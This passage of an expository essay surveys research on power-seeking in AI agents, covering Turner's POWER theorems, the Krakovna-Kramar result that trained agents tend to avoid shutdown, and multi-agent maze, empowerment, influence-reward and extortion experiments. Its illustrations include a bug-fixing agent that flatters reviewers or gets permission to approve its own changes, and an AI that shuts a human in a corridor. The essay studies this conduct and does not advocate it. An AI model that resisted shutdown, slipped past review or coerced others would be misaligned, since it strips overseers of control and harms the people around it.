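These two probabilities can be very different. Turner's theorems cover policies that are optimal for a reward function, but developers deploy neural networks trained with rewards. In a note at the top of a post by Stavrianos, a researcher he mentored, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He thinks reward often works more like a learning rate, which determines how much a network changes after each example.

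The simplest kind of reinforcement learning for neural networks shows what he means. After the network takes action a in state s, training changes its adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = αR∇log π(a|s)

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the action. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing θ would make the action more likely. The reward multiplies the learning rate, so a large reward strengthens whatever the network just did by a large amount. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or want more of it.

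Suppose the company rewards the bug-fixing agent for every approved fix. If the agent writes clear explanations and reviewers approve its fixes, training strengthens that habit. If it never tries threatening a reviewer, it never receives a reward that strengthens threats, even if threats would have earned more. The trained network might therefore make no threats even if the optimal policy for this reward would make many. But if the agent happened to flatter a reviewer and got a quick approval, training would strengthen flattery, whether or not the agent wanted influence.

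In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes a related complaint, which he calls the wise fool problem. Many arguments assume that an agent is wise enough to disempower humanity, but model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning that cannot capture even human thought. He warns against confusing what training rewards with what a network learns to pursue.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to extend Turner's result to trained agents. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learned one of them. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or avoid it. Training did not settle how much the agent values situations it never encountered, so many of these goals give it a reason to keep running. Krakovna and Kramar prove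 that, under their assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

In the gatekeeper example, suppose training has taught the agent to value the better of the two open outcomes at 0.9, while its values for the six outcomes behind the door are still random and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of the six is worth more than 0.9 is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, compared with 75% when all the values were random. If the better open outcome is worth only 0.5, the chance is about 98%. Training an agent to be satisfied with what it can reach alone therefore makes it less likely to want the gatekeeper's help, but it may still want that help if there are many outcomes behind the door whose values training hasn't shaped.

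The calculation assumes that training gives no information about how the agent values untested outcomes. Thorstad would object that a system trained on a vast range of human writing does not value new situations at random. Krakovna and Kramar's result also holds only if the agent has learned a goal rather than a collection of habits. As Thorstad points out, it concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not the pursuit of power. The result brings the theorems closer to real systems, but it does not show that trained agents want influence over others.

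### Which premises survive

None of these objections refutes the convergence thesis's premise that influence is useful for many goals. But the claim that agents will therefore seek influence holds only if gaining it takes little effort or risk, others respond fairly predictably, and the agent has a broad goal or many tasks ahead of it and doesn't object to the necessary methods more strongly than it wants the influence.

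The premise that we can predict behaviour by counting goals is weaker. It holds only where training has not settled the agent's values and the agent cares about the differences between the outcomes we count. Even then, we may not be able to use it to predict which colleagues the agent will try to win over. The earlier arguments also do not establish that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

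The argument from maximising control keeps its main premise, that an agent whose final goal is control gains something from every predictable follower, because this premise does not depend on random goals. The argument is now weakest in assuming that rewarding a network for control makes control its goal. If Turner is right, the reward might only teach the network habits that gave it control in training, and these need not include seeking status when it first meets other agents.

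These objections weaken the selection argument least, because it doesn't rely on random desires or optimal policies. LeCun and Zador's argument even partly supports it. If competition within social species produced the drive to dominate, competition among AI agents could produce something similar, unless developers select against it.

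## Whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss

Suppose the bug-fixing agent persuades an administrator to let it approve its own changes. It can now release fixes without waiting, and its reviewer can no longer veto them. If the reviewer only wanted working software, it wouldn't have used the veto, and it now has more time for other work. If it wanted to block some of the changes, the agent's new power leaves the reviewer worse off. Influence-seeking is much more worrying if most gains in power leave someone else worse off, and we can't determine whether they do from the theorems about a single agent.

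### When rewards add up to a constant

Stavrianos extended Turner's measure, POWER, to games with several players. Each player has a goal, drawn at random, which the others may not know. All the players act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on its own goal and on everybody's actions. The POWER of player i is

POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

σ is the full set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ is the same set without player i's strategy, and f is the reward player i can expect from action a if its goal is t. The maximum is over the player's actions, and the average E is over its goals. So POWER is how well a player could do on average if it always chose its best action while the others kept their strategies.

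The theorem applies to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to a constant c. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares each player's best action with the action it actually takes. The best action gives the player at least as much reward, so its POWER is at least its expected reward. The players' POWERs therefore add up to at least c, the total of their expected rewards. The two totals are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player could do better by acting differently.

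In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, so the rewards always add up to 0, and c is 0. Suppose the other player always shows heads and the matcher chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The matcher's POWER is 1, because it could win every round by always showing heads. The other player's POWER is 0, because the matcher will match either side half the time. The total is therefore 1, which is more than c. If both players always show heads, the total is 2, because the matcher already wins every round and the other player could do so by switching to tails. If both choose at random, the total is 0, because neither can do better by changing strategy.

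The total exceeds the constant when players make mistakes, because each player's POWER includes what it could win from the others' mistakes. Both players can have the power to win even though they can't both win. Stavrianos admits it seems strange that the players' collective power falls as they get better. He explains that a player who improves takes away the others' chances to exploit its mistakes. He uses the term "power-scarcity" for the general idea that one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense, and suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take more of the opportunities open to them.

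A player's POWER does not depend on its own strategy. When the player who always shows heads starts choosing at random, its POWER stays at 0 and the matcher's falls from 1 to 0. So within a fixed game, an agent can gain POWER only by changing what the others do. This gives it a direct reason to want influence over them, but players who each act once, at the same moment, cannot influence each other.

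The theorem also applies to longer contests such as chess, because each position is the start of a new constant-sum game. If both players would play perfectly from then on, any position that gives White more POWER gives Black less by the same amount.

When three or more agents compete for a fixed total, some of them can still gain by cooperating. If three agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time, two of them can form an alliance and gain ten hours each while the third loses twenty. An agent in a constant-sum game may therefore still want some of the others to like it.

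### Games with something to share

Most working relationships are not constant-sum. In the reviewing game described earlier, a review is worth 3 to the agent that receives it, so an agent's POWER is 3 if its colleague reviews its work and 0 if not, regardless of its own choice. The two agents' POWERs add up to 0 if neither reviews, 3 if one does and 6 if both do. The agents can therefore gain power together, although at the equilibrium of a single round neither agent reviews, so neither has any power.

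Agents with the same goal can also end up with little power. Suppose two agents each receive 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use an old one, and 0 if they use different ones. Each has a POWER of 2 when both use the new format and 1 when both use the old one. Both situations are equilibria because neither agent would gain by switching alone. Stavrianos suspects that when players have identical rewards, their total power equals the sum of the most power each could have. In this example, that is true if the agents settle on the new format, but not if they are stuck with the old one. If one agent could persuade the other to switch with it, both agents' power would double.

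Stavrianos describes a spectrum from constant-sum games to games with identical rewards. The convergence thesis is mostly about unrelated goals, which lie somewhere in between, and his theorem does not cover them.

### An AI that learns against a fixed human

Harris followed his single-agent mazes with experiments on this middle region, in which one agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. He first trains the human agent while the AI agent moves at random, and finds the best policy for each of many reward functions. He then freezes these policies and trains the AI agent to do as well as possible against them. Finally, he calculates each agent's POWER in every state, averaged over pairs of reward functions. The AI's policies are optimal, but the human's are out of date because the human agent learned them before the AI could plan.

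Harris chose this procedure because he expects powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that people will hardly seem to learn at all. The procedure also avoids a technical problem. If both agents adapted to each other, there might be several Nash equilibria with different rewards, and so no single value for the POWER a state gives.

His smallest world is a three-by-three grid. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, which makes 81 joint states. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so neither can block the other.

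When both agents always have the same reward function, they have the same POWER in every state, because they always receive the same reward at the same time. More surprisingly, the human agent's POWER is 0.914 when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.921 when they swap places. When the two share a goal, the human agent benefits slightly more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own, because the AI is the better planner.

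Harris then gave the agents unrelated goals by drawing their reward functions independently. The human now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default, because nobody gave the agents opposing goals.

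Despite the negative correlation, the AI had little reason to restrict the human, because its POWER depended on its own position and hardly at all on the human's. The human lost POWER because the AI had room to pursue its own goal. If anything, the human had a reason to restrict the AI, but its policies were frozen, so it could not act on this.

Harris also asked how similar the agents' goals must be to remove the conflict. He gave the agents identical reward functions with some probability and unrelated ones otherwise. This probability equals the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2.

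Harris acknowledges that the figure of 0.2 depends on this way of mixing goals. Under his scheme, one AI in five shares the human's goal completely and the other four have unrelated goals. A human who meets one of those four is in the same position as before. The threshold might be different if every AI shared a fifth of the human's concerns. Harris also warns that a correlation can be misleading. An AI's rewards could match the human's in almost every state, but the AI would head for the few states it likes best, and those could be the ones the human likes least.

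Outside the model, agents with identical goals may still come into conflict. A reader asked Harris about two agents who want to build the same house but cannot tell what the other is thinking. Each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other gets the house wrong, and they could end up fighting over them. Harris replied that his model offers little insight into this case, because his AI has all the information it needs about the human's policy.

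### A maze where agents can block each other

The agents on the small grid came into conflict even though they could not get in each other's way and did not want opposite things. This happened because each agent's reward depends on the positions of both agents, as Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) point out in a footnote in *Instrumental convergence*. When the AI moves to another cell, the human faces a completely different set of rewards, even if it has stayed where it was.

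The result depends on this assumption. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, its POWER would depend only on its own position. Since the 81 states include every combination of the two agents' positions equally often, the correlation between their POWERs would then be exactly zero.

In these experiments, an agent's goals depend on the other agent's position as much as on its own. People's goals often depend on what others are doing, and the bug-fixing agent's goal depends on whether its reviewer is busy, but two agents working on separate tasks rarely have goals that depend equally on both positions. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much agents with unrelated goals get in each other's way when they can't block each other.

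In a larger experiment, Harris and simonsdsuo used a maze of 31 cells, again with unrelated goals. They tested planning horizons of about one step (γ = 0.1) and about 100 steps (γ = 0.99). In half of the runs, the two agents could not be in the same cell, so an agent standing in a corridor blocked it. The correlations between the agents' POWERs were as follows.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
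|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing a cell eased the conflict between short-sighted agents. Adjacent agents may block each other's next step, so both have more POWER when they are apart. In one state, for example, the AI is in a corridor right beside the human. In another, the human is in the same place but the AI is at a junction further away, where it has more options. When the agents could share a cell, the human had more POWER with the AI beside it (0.680) than with the AI at the junction (0.653). Under the rule, these values fell to 0.640 and 0.651, so the human was better off with the AI at the junction.

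For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. If the human is inside and the AI is close to the entrance, the AI can shut the human in. The human's POWER is much lower in the two cells where this can happen, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in one of them. Here the AI gains power over the human at the human's expense, and it values that power for goals that have nothing to do with the human's.

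Harris and simonsdsuo report anecdotally that signs of this trap appeared fairly abruptly when γ rose somewhere above 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps. If this is right, an agent that shows no interest in restricting others at one planning horizon might restrict them at a slightly longer one. But a longer horizon did not increase conflict by itself, since when the agents could share a cell, the far-sighted ones were less opposed to each other than the short-sighted ones.

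The value of the trap may also depend on how the experiment assigns rewards. If the AI's reward depends on both positions, it gains a lot by holding the human still, because it can then choose its own position without the human's movements changing the reward. An AI rewarded only for its own position would mainly need the human out of its way, so the trap might be useful only when the human was otherwise likely to block a corridor it needed.

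The other important assumption is that the human never adapts. A person who had been shut in once would avoid the corridor or learn to wait until the AI had passed. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge that their AI learns strictly faster than the human. Harris has also said that his measure is of little use for a chess game between equals, because it would have to treat one player as a superintelligent opponent.

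They are similarly cautious about how general their results are. They ran hundreds of experiments but could report only a few in detail, and they call their evidence anecdotal. They drew rewards evenly between 0 and 1, whereas in the real world a few outcomes often matter far more than the rest. The AI's random behaviour while the human was learning also mattered, since early tests suggested that a fixed routine would have made the human easier to exploit. They believe that misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say that they could be wrong and that being wrong would be good news.

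A single correlation also averages over many situations. Harris gives the example of two friends playing *Minecraft*, a video game about mining and building. Both may gain from building together and so have positively correlated POWER overall, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold. Similarly, colleagues who usually benefit from each other's work can still compete for the only reviewer free that afternoon.

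### Sharing control of one environment

The same question arises for agents that maximise empowerment, the amount of information their actions can carry into what they later sense. Suppose two people stand at opposite ends of a staircase, each with a switch that toggles the same lamp. Each person has one bit of control over the lamp if the other leaves their switch alone, but none if the other flips theirs at random. If each had a separate lamp, each would have one bit of control whatever the other did.

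Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, analyse situations like this with a tool from telecommunications, the multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. The two agents are the senders, and the next state of their environment is the receiver. Their actions can affect anyone's sensors only through that state, so it acts as a bottleneck. If R is the state that results from actions A and B, the agents' combined control cannot exceed I(A, B; R), the information that both actions together carry into the state. Usually only one of the agents can have as much control as it would have alone.

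Many cases lie between the shared lamp and the separate ones, and in these one agent's gain is partly the other's loss. Suppose two agents each decide whether to add a job to a queue, and both see only the queue's length, which is 0, 1 or 2. If they decide independently, they can have at most 1.5 bits of control between them, so if one has a full bit, only half a bit is left for the other.

Coordination can increase agents' total power. Suppose two agents steer a cart by each pressing left or right. If they press the same button, the cart goes that way, and if they press different ones, it goes left or right at random. Agents that act independently can control at most half a bit of the cart's direction between them. Agents that always press the same button control a full bit, because the cart never moves at random. Coordination therefore doubles the total in this example, and Capdepuy and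 colleagues found no larger increase in a numerical search through small channels.

To gain this extra control, coordinated agents need some common information, such as a signal for both to press left. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that if we leave out whatever this information settles, coordination adds nothing to what the agents can control. The agents on the cart can carry out a shared plan better, but neither gains any freedom to depart from it. An agent that wrote the plan could benefit a great deal from this coordination.

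Summarising Capdepuy's work, Salge and colleagues report that the result of selfish empowerment depends heavily on the situation. Sometimes one agent can gain empowerment only if the other loses it, sometimes both end up with a lot, and sometimes they reach a more complicated balance resembling a Nash equilibrium. They add that nobody has yet fully classified which situations lead to which result.

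### Pendulums and flocks

More recent simulations show some of these results in moving bodies. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use a different model from telecommunications, the interference channel, in which every sender has its own receiver. Each agent tries to control only its own future, and the effects of the others' actions reach it as noise. In the simplest case, with only one quantity to control, its empowerment is

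½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I)) bits

where S is the strength of the agent's effect on what it senses, N is the noise in its sensor and I is the disturbance from other agents. If S is 3, N is 1 and nobody else is acting, the agent has one bit of empowerment. If others cause a disturbance of 2, it has half a bit. It would get the lost half back if they kept still.

Each agent has limited effort, so it concentrates on the actions that have the most effect given the current disturbance. This changes the disturbance for the other agents, who adjust in turn. The program repeats the calculation until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. The agents then move in whichever direction increases their empowerment.

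In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. Each agent controls one pendulum and senses only that pendulum's angle. A pendulum balanced upright offers a lot of control, because a small push decides which way it will fall. When one agent was much stronger than the other, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the two were about equally strong, both could get upright at once. Each then had high empowerment, but generally less than a strong agent had when it dominated a weak one.

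The strong agent does not aim to subdue the weak one. It senses only its own angle and treats the other's movements as noise, so its dominance is a by-product of getting upright. An agent that wanted dominance would have a reason to retie the tendon if somebody cut it, but this one would not. Shah and colleagues contrast their agents with those of Jaques and colleagues, which were rewarded for changing what other agents did. They think empowerment could also measure influence over others, but leave this for future work.

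The weaker pendulum is held down in either case, but the by-product is easier to prevent, because separating the two agents or making them equally strong would be enough. The researchers fixed the partner's strength in advance, so the simulation doesn't show what a strong agent would do if it could choose that strength itself. It might well prefer its partner to stay weak, because a dominant agent has more empowerment than either of two equals.

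In a larger simulation, 125 agents move around at a constant speed. A built-in rule turns each agent towards the average direction of its neighbours, and each can also steer. When the agents did not steer, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell because the flock determined where each agent went. When they steered to increase their own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. This split was a shared gain, since average empowerment stayed much higher than when all the agents moved the same way.

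The researchers also changed whose empowerment the agents were maximising. When one pendulum worked to increase another's empowerment, the other could swing upright even though its own motor was too weak to do this alone. In a flock of 100, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader moved against the rest of the flock, who lined up with one another. Its empowerment rose at the expense of the others' freedom of direction, which they gave up without being forced to.

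Agents that each try to keep their options open can still stay together as a flock. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents that seek control in a slightly different sense (Matthew Turner, a physicist, not the Turner who defined POWER). Each agent sees the others as dark patches on a ring of 40 sensors. At every step, it can go straight at one of three speeds or turn slightly left or right. It looks four steps ahead, counts the different views each move would make available, leaving out any that follow a collision, and chooses the move with the most.

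Groups of 50 such agents formed a tight flock in which nearly all moved the same way, scoring about 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that all directions are identical. They collided between a hundred and a thousand times less often than in a comparison without this motive. Nobody had programmed them to stay together, line up or avoid each other. When an agent has close neighbours moving in the same direction, it can change its view in many ways by shifting its position a little, so having neighbours gives it more options.

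Both sets of agents try to keep their options open, but they sense different things. Charlesworth and Turner's agents benefit from having neighbours to look at. Shah and colleagues' agents sense only their own direction, and neighbours interfere by pulling on it. The built-in alignment rule, which Charlesworth and Turner's agents don't have, makes this interference worse. So whether an agent that seeks control gains or loses from having others around depends on what its designers let it sense.

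Even the agents that stay together in a flock aren't seeking influence. Each of Charlesworth and Turner's agents predicts that the others will keep moving in a straight line at a fixed speed whatever it does, so it can't plan to change where they go. When choosing its next move, each of Shah and colleagues' agents likewise assumes that the others will do nothing. Agents like these may crowd, obstruct or help one another, but seeking status requires an agent to anticipate how others will respond to it.

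### What decides between conflict and shared gain

Rivalry depends partly on how many good options there are. Suppose two agents each need one of n machines, and only one agent can use each machine. Each agent's value for each machine is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent that chooses first gets an expected value of n/(n + 1), and the other gets (n − 1)/n. With two machines, these are 0.67 and 0.5, so choosing first is worth about 0.17. With ten machines, they are 0.91 and 0.90, and choosing first is worth less than 0.01.

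Raising one agent's chance of going first lowers the other's by the same amount, so the contest over who goes first is constant-sum even though the agents' goals are unrelated. But if there are ten machines, competing to go first is hardly worth any effort. By this reasoning, agents with different tasks should compete hard for a company's only reviewer and much less for one of ten.

Agents with similar goals can compete harder. If both agents rate the machines in the same way, the one that chooses second always loses its favourite. With ten machines it expects 0.82, which makes choosing first worth 0.09, ten times as much as when their ratings were unrelated. Harris finds that identical goals remove all conflict, but his agents receive the same reward from the same joint state, so each benefits when the other does well. Two agents that each want the fastest machine for themselves have the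 same preference, but only one can satisfy it. The similar preferences of AI agents from the same developer are therefore reassuring only if the agents also care about one another's results.

Relative strength and the ability to respond also matter. Equal pendulums could both stand upright, while unequal ones generally could not, and Harris's human could do nothing about the trap. This suggests that agents of similar strength would fight less, or at least that both would lose something by fighting. But neither set of experiments tests this properly, because Harris's human cannot adapt and the pendulums cannot restrict each other on purpose.

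A better experiment would put two agents with unrelated goals in the 31-cell maze and train them in turn, each against the other's latest policy, until neither could improve. The researchers would repeat the training from many starting points, because the agents might settle into different equilibria, and would report the range of results. They would also vary how much faster one agent learns than the other, from equal speeds to the extreme gap in Harris's experiment. If the negative correlation between the agents' POWERs faded as their learning speeds became equal, the conflict in his results would have come mainly from the AI's dominance.

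The researchers should run each version twice, once with rewards that depend on both agents' positions and once with rewards that depend only on the agent's own. With the second kind of reward, the correlation must be zero when the agents can share a cell, which would be a useful check on the program. Any conflict that appeared with those rewards when the agents could not share a cell would have to come from blocking.

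Finally, the maze could include a gate that either agent can lock by giving up a little reward, shutting the other in. An agent that locked the gate only when the other was about to get in its way would be removing an obstacle. If it also gave up reward to lock the gate when the other was nowhere near its route, and did so across many different goals, it would be seeking power over an equal.

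## Whether influence takes the form of cooperation or coercion

Locking a gate is a crude way to gain power over an equal, and an agent usually has other ways to influence what somebody does. The bug-fixing agent can give its reviewer useful information, shut out a rival for the reviewer's time, or make its own help depend on how quickly the reviewer works. The information benefits the reviewer, the exclusion harms the rival, and the conditional help may be a fair bargain or extortion. Researchers studied these kinds of influence in simple games long before language models could act as agents, and began repeating some of this work with language models in 2025.

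### Influence by informing

When Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for changing what others did, some of the agents learned to do it by giving the others information. Each agent received

r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the game, c is the reward for social influence, and α and β set how much each one counts. An agent's influence on a colleague depends on what the colleague would probably have done if the agent had acted differently. The influence reward is

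c = D[p(b | a) ‖ p(b)]

summed over all the colleagues. Here p(b | a) gives the probability of each of the colleague's actions after what the agent actually did, and p(b) is the average of these probabilities over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same.

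Suppose a colleague goes north 90% of the time if the agent moves and 10% of the time if it stands still. If the agent does each half the time, the colleague goes north half the time, and the agent gets about 0.53 bits of influence from either action. If the agent moves only one time in ten, the colleague goes north 18% of the time. Moving then gets the agent about 1.79 bits, because it shifts the colleague's behaviour far from its average, while standing still gets only about 0.04. The average, weighted by how often the agent does each, is 0.21 bits, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

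Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two five-agent games where an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so greedy picking can leave none for anyone. Agents can also fire a beam, which loses them 1 point and any agent it hits 50. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by leaving others to clean the river or limit their picking, and ordinary learning agents struggle to cooperate.

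The researchers compared their agents with agents trained by A3C, a standard learning algorithm, and with agents that could see what the others did but received no reward for influence. Seeing the others' actions helped, but the influence reward eventually produced significantly higher totals in both games. They also tested the influence reward on agents that could send symbols to one another, and on agents that estimated their own influence by learning to predict the others. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises agents for earning much more or less than the rest of the group.

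| Training method | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| A3C alone | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by predicting others | 392 | 588 |

The totals are for the best settings the researchers found and exclude *Harvest* runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Those runs had very high totals because one fewer agent was depleting the apples, so a high total doesn't always mean that the agents cooperated. Agents trained with the influence reward still did best when the researchers weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared them.

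In one *Cleanup* group, only one agent received the influence reward. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but this one moved only when going after an apple. Agents that couldn't see the apples could therefore tell from its movements whether there were any. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the dance honeybees use to tell each other about food.

The agent had to be informative because the others had no reason to respond to it otherwise. The experiment with symbols shows this most clearly. Jaques and colleagues trained the agents' movements only on the reward from the game, so a listener could ignore any message that didn't help it get apples. Listeners did ignore most messages, and influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that responded more to messages also tended to earn more, with a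 correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Perhaps better learners were better at both, but we would expect this pattern if the messages were useful.

If others are not free to ignore an agent, its influence need not be informative. The agent could fine others for coming near its favourite apples, which would change what they did without helping them. It could also lie to an agent it would never meet again. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time. In the best setting for influence through actions in *Cleanup*, the agents being influenced also received an influence reward, so they had a reason to respond even to useless signals. A language-model agent trained to be helpful may be in a similar position if it acts on other agents' messages whether or not it gains anything.

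The influence reward does not depend on whether the influence helps anyone, as Shah and colleagues point out. Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in a small world where one agent could either eat from an endless supply of apples or open a box in which another agent was trapped. An agent trained only to collect apples never opened the box, while one with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box brought a burst of influence because it changed what the other agent did. If shutting the box had changed the other agent's behaviour as much, the reward would have encouraged that too.

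### Influence by shutting out rivals

Agents can also learn to disable one another without any reward for influence. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called *Gathering*. Each apple an agent collected gave it a reward of 1, and apples grew back after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gained or lost reward from a hit, so the only reason to fire was to collect apples without competition.

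After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose A apples grow per step, the two agents share them equally, and each can pick at most one per step. Removing the rival takes k steps of aiming, during which the agent picks nothing, and the rival is then gone for N steps.

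If A is 1 or less, the agent picks twice as many apples alone as it does when sharing, and aiming is worthwhile if N is greater than k. If A is 1.5, the agent already gets 0.75 apples per step when it shares, so being alone adds only 0.25, and N must be more than three times k for aiming to be worthwhile. If A is 1.8, N must be more than nine times k. If A is 2 or more, both agents can pick at full speed together, so removing the rival wastes time.

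An agent that fires at a rival gives up apples now for more apples later, so a longer planning horizon should make it more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues found this, except when apples were so plentiful that no agent learned to fire much. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. These agents had to learn to target each other, whereas the stronger of Shah and colleagues' two pendulums held the weaker one down without having that as a goal.

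More capable agents were more aggressive in *Gathering* but more cooperative in *Wolfpack*, where two wolves chase a prey and both get a reward if they are close together when one catches it. Wolves with larger networks cooperated more because hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Wolves also cooperated more when a joint catch was worth more. In *Gathering* the other agent only takes apples, so greater skill helps an agent get rid of a competitor, while in *Wolfpack* the other agent adds to the catch, so greater skill helps the two work together.

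None of these agents planned to gain power. Each one treated the other as part of its surroundings and learned by trial and error which actions led to apples. Training reinforced disabling a rival only because it helped them get apples. This is some of the clearest evidence that power over another agent can emerge as a means to an ordinary goal, though only in a game that provides a weapon and no penalty for using it.

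### Influence through extortion

An agent that needs another agent's cooperation would lose it by removing that agent, but it can make its own cooperation conditional on what the other does. The standard setting for studying this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. As in the reviewing game described earlier, each player does better by defecting in a single round, but can respond to the other's last move when they play repeatedly.

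*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that some simple strategies can force the other player to accept an unfair share, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. In a game between players X and Y, X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round: p₁ if both cooperated, p₂ if only X did, p₃ if only Y did, and p₄ if neither did.

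Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but there is a shorter route to the same result. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four ways over a very long game. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Its strategy also makes it cooperate in a share p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. These must be equal, so

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

X controls the four numbers that multiply the shares. Suppose it wants its gain above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, to be three times Y's. For each result, it calculates

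(X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1)

which gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. It divides these by 26, so that all its probabilities will lie between 0 and 1, and sets the four multipliers equal to them. X then cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after Y alone cooperated, and never after mutual defection. If x and y are the players' average scores, the equation becomes

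x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

This derivation holds whatever strategy Y uses. Y can raise or lower both scores, but each point Y gains gives X three. Press and Dyson also prove that Y would gain no advantage from remembering more than the last round.

If Y always cooperates, seven rounds in eleven end in mutual cooperation, and X defects in the other four. Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, or about 3.73. If Y always defects, both get 1. Y's best reply is therefore to always cooperate, although X then gets almost twice as much. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that kept making small changes to improve its own score against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In every case they tried, X ended up with the highest score its strategy allows, about 3.94, and Y got 1.59.

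X cannot be arbitrarily greedy. With a factor of 10, if Y cooperates fully, Y gets about 1.31 and X about 4.13. As the factor grows, X's score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y with no reason to cooperate. X depends on Y's cooperation and cannot set its own score.

However, other strategies in the same family let X hold Y's average score at any chosen value between 1 and 3, whatever Y does. X could therefore train Y by changing this value from time to time to reward a habit X chooses. This would give X leverage over how Y develops as well as over what Y does now.

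### Why generosity spreads in populations

If both players use the extortion strategy with factor 3, their payoffs x and y must satisfy x − 1 = 3(y − 1) and y − 1 = 3(x − 1). The only solution is that both get 1, the same as if both always defected. Extortion therefore works less well as it becomes more common.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for strategies that would do better in a population whose members copy whoever scores well. They found that generous strategies did. A generous player is willing to cooperate every time, and it punishes defection only mildly. If the two players fall short of full cooperation, it loses more than its partner does. An example with the payoffs above is a strategy that enforces

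3 − x = 3(3 − y)

so that the generous player falls three times as far below 3 as its partner.

Two generous players get 3 each. When a generous player meets an extorter with factor 3, both equations must hold, so the generous player gets 1.5 and the extorter gets 2.5. The extorter outscores its partner, but it would have got 3 by being generous too. Against another extorter it gets 1, while a generous player would get 1.5. If everyone plays everyone else, the generous players have the higher average whenever there are more than four players in total, whatever the mix. With fewer than four, the extorters do, because outscoring their partners matters more than what they could gain by cooperating more.

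Stewart and Plotkin proved similar results for a slightly different set of payoffs and a much wider range of strategies. In their simulations of 100 players, populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed any strategy based on the previous round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

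Extorters could try to recognise one another and cooperate among themselves. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this would give them only a short-lived advantage, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also concludes that evolution does not end in extortion, though extortion can help cooperation get started.

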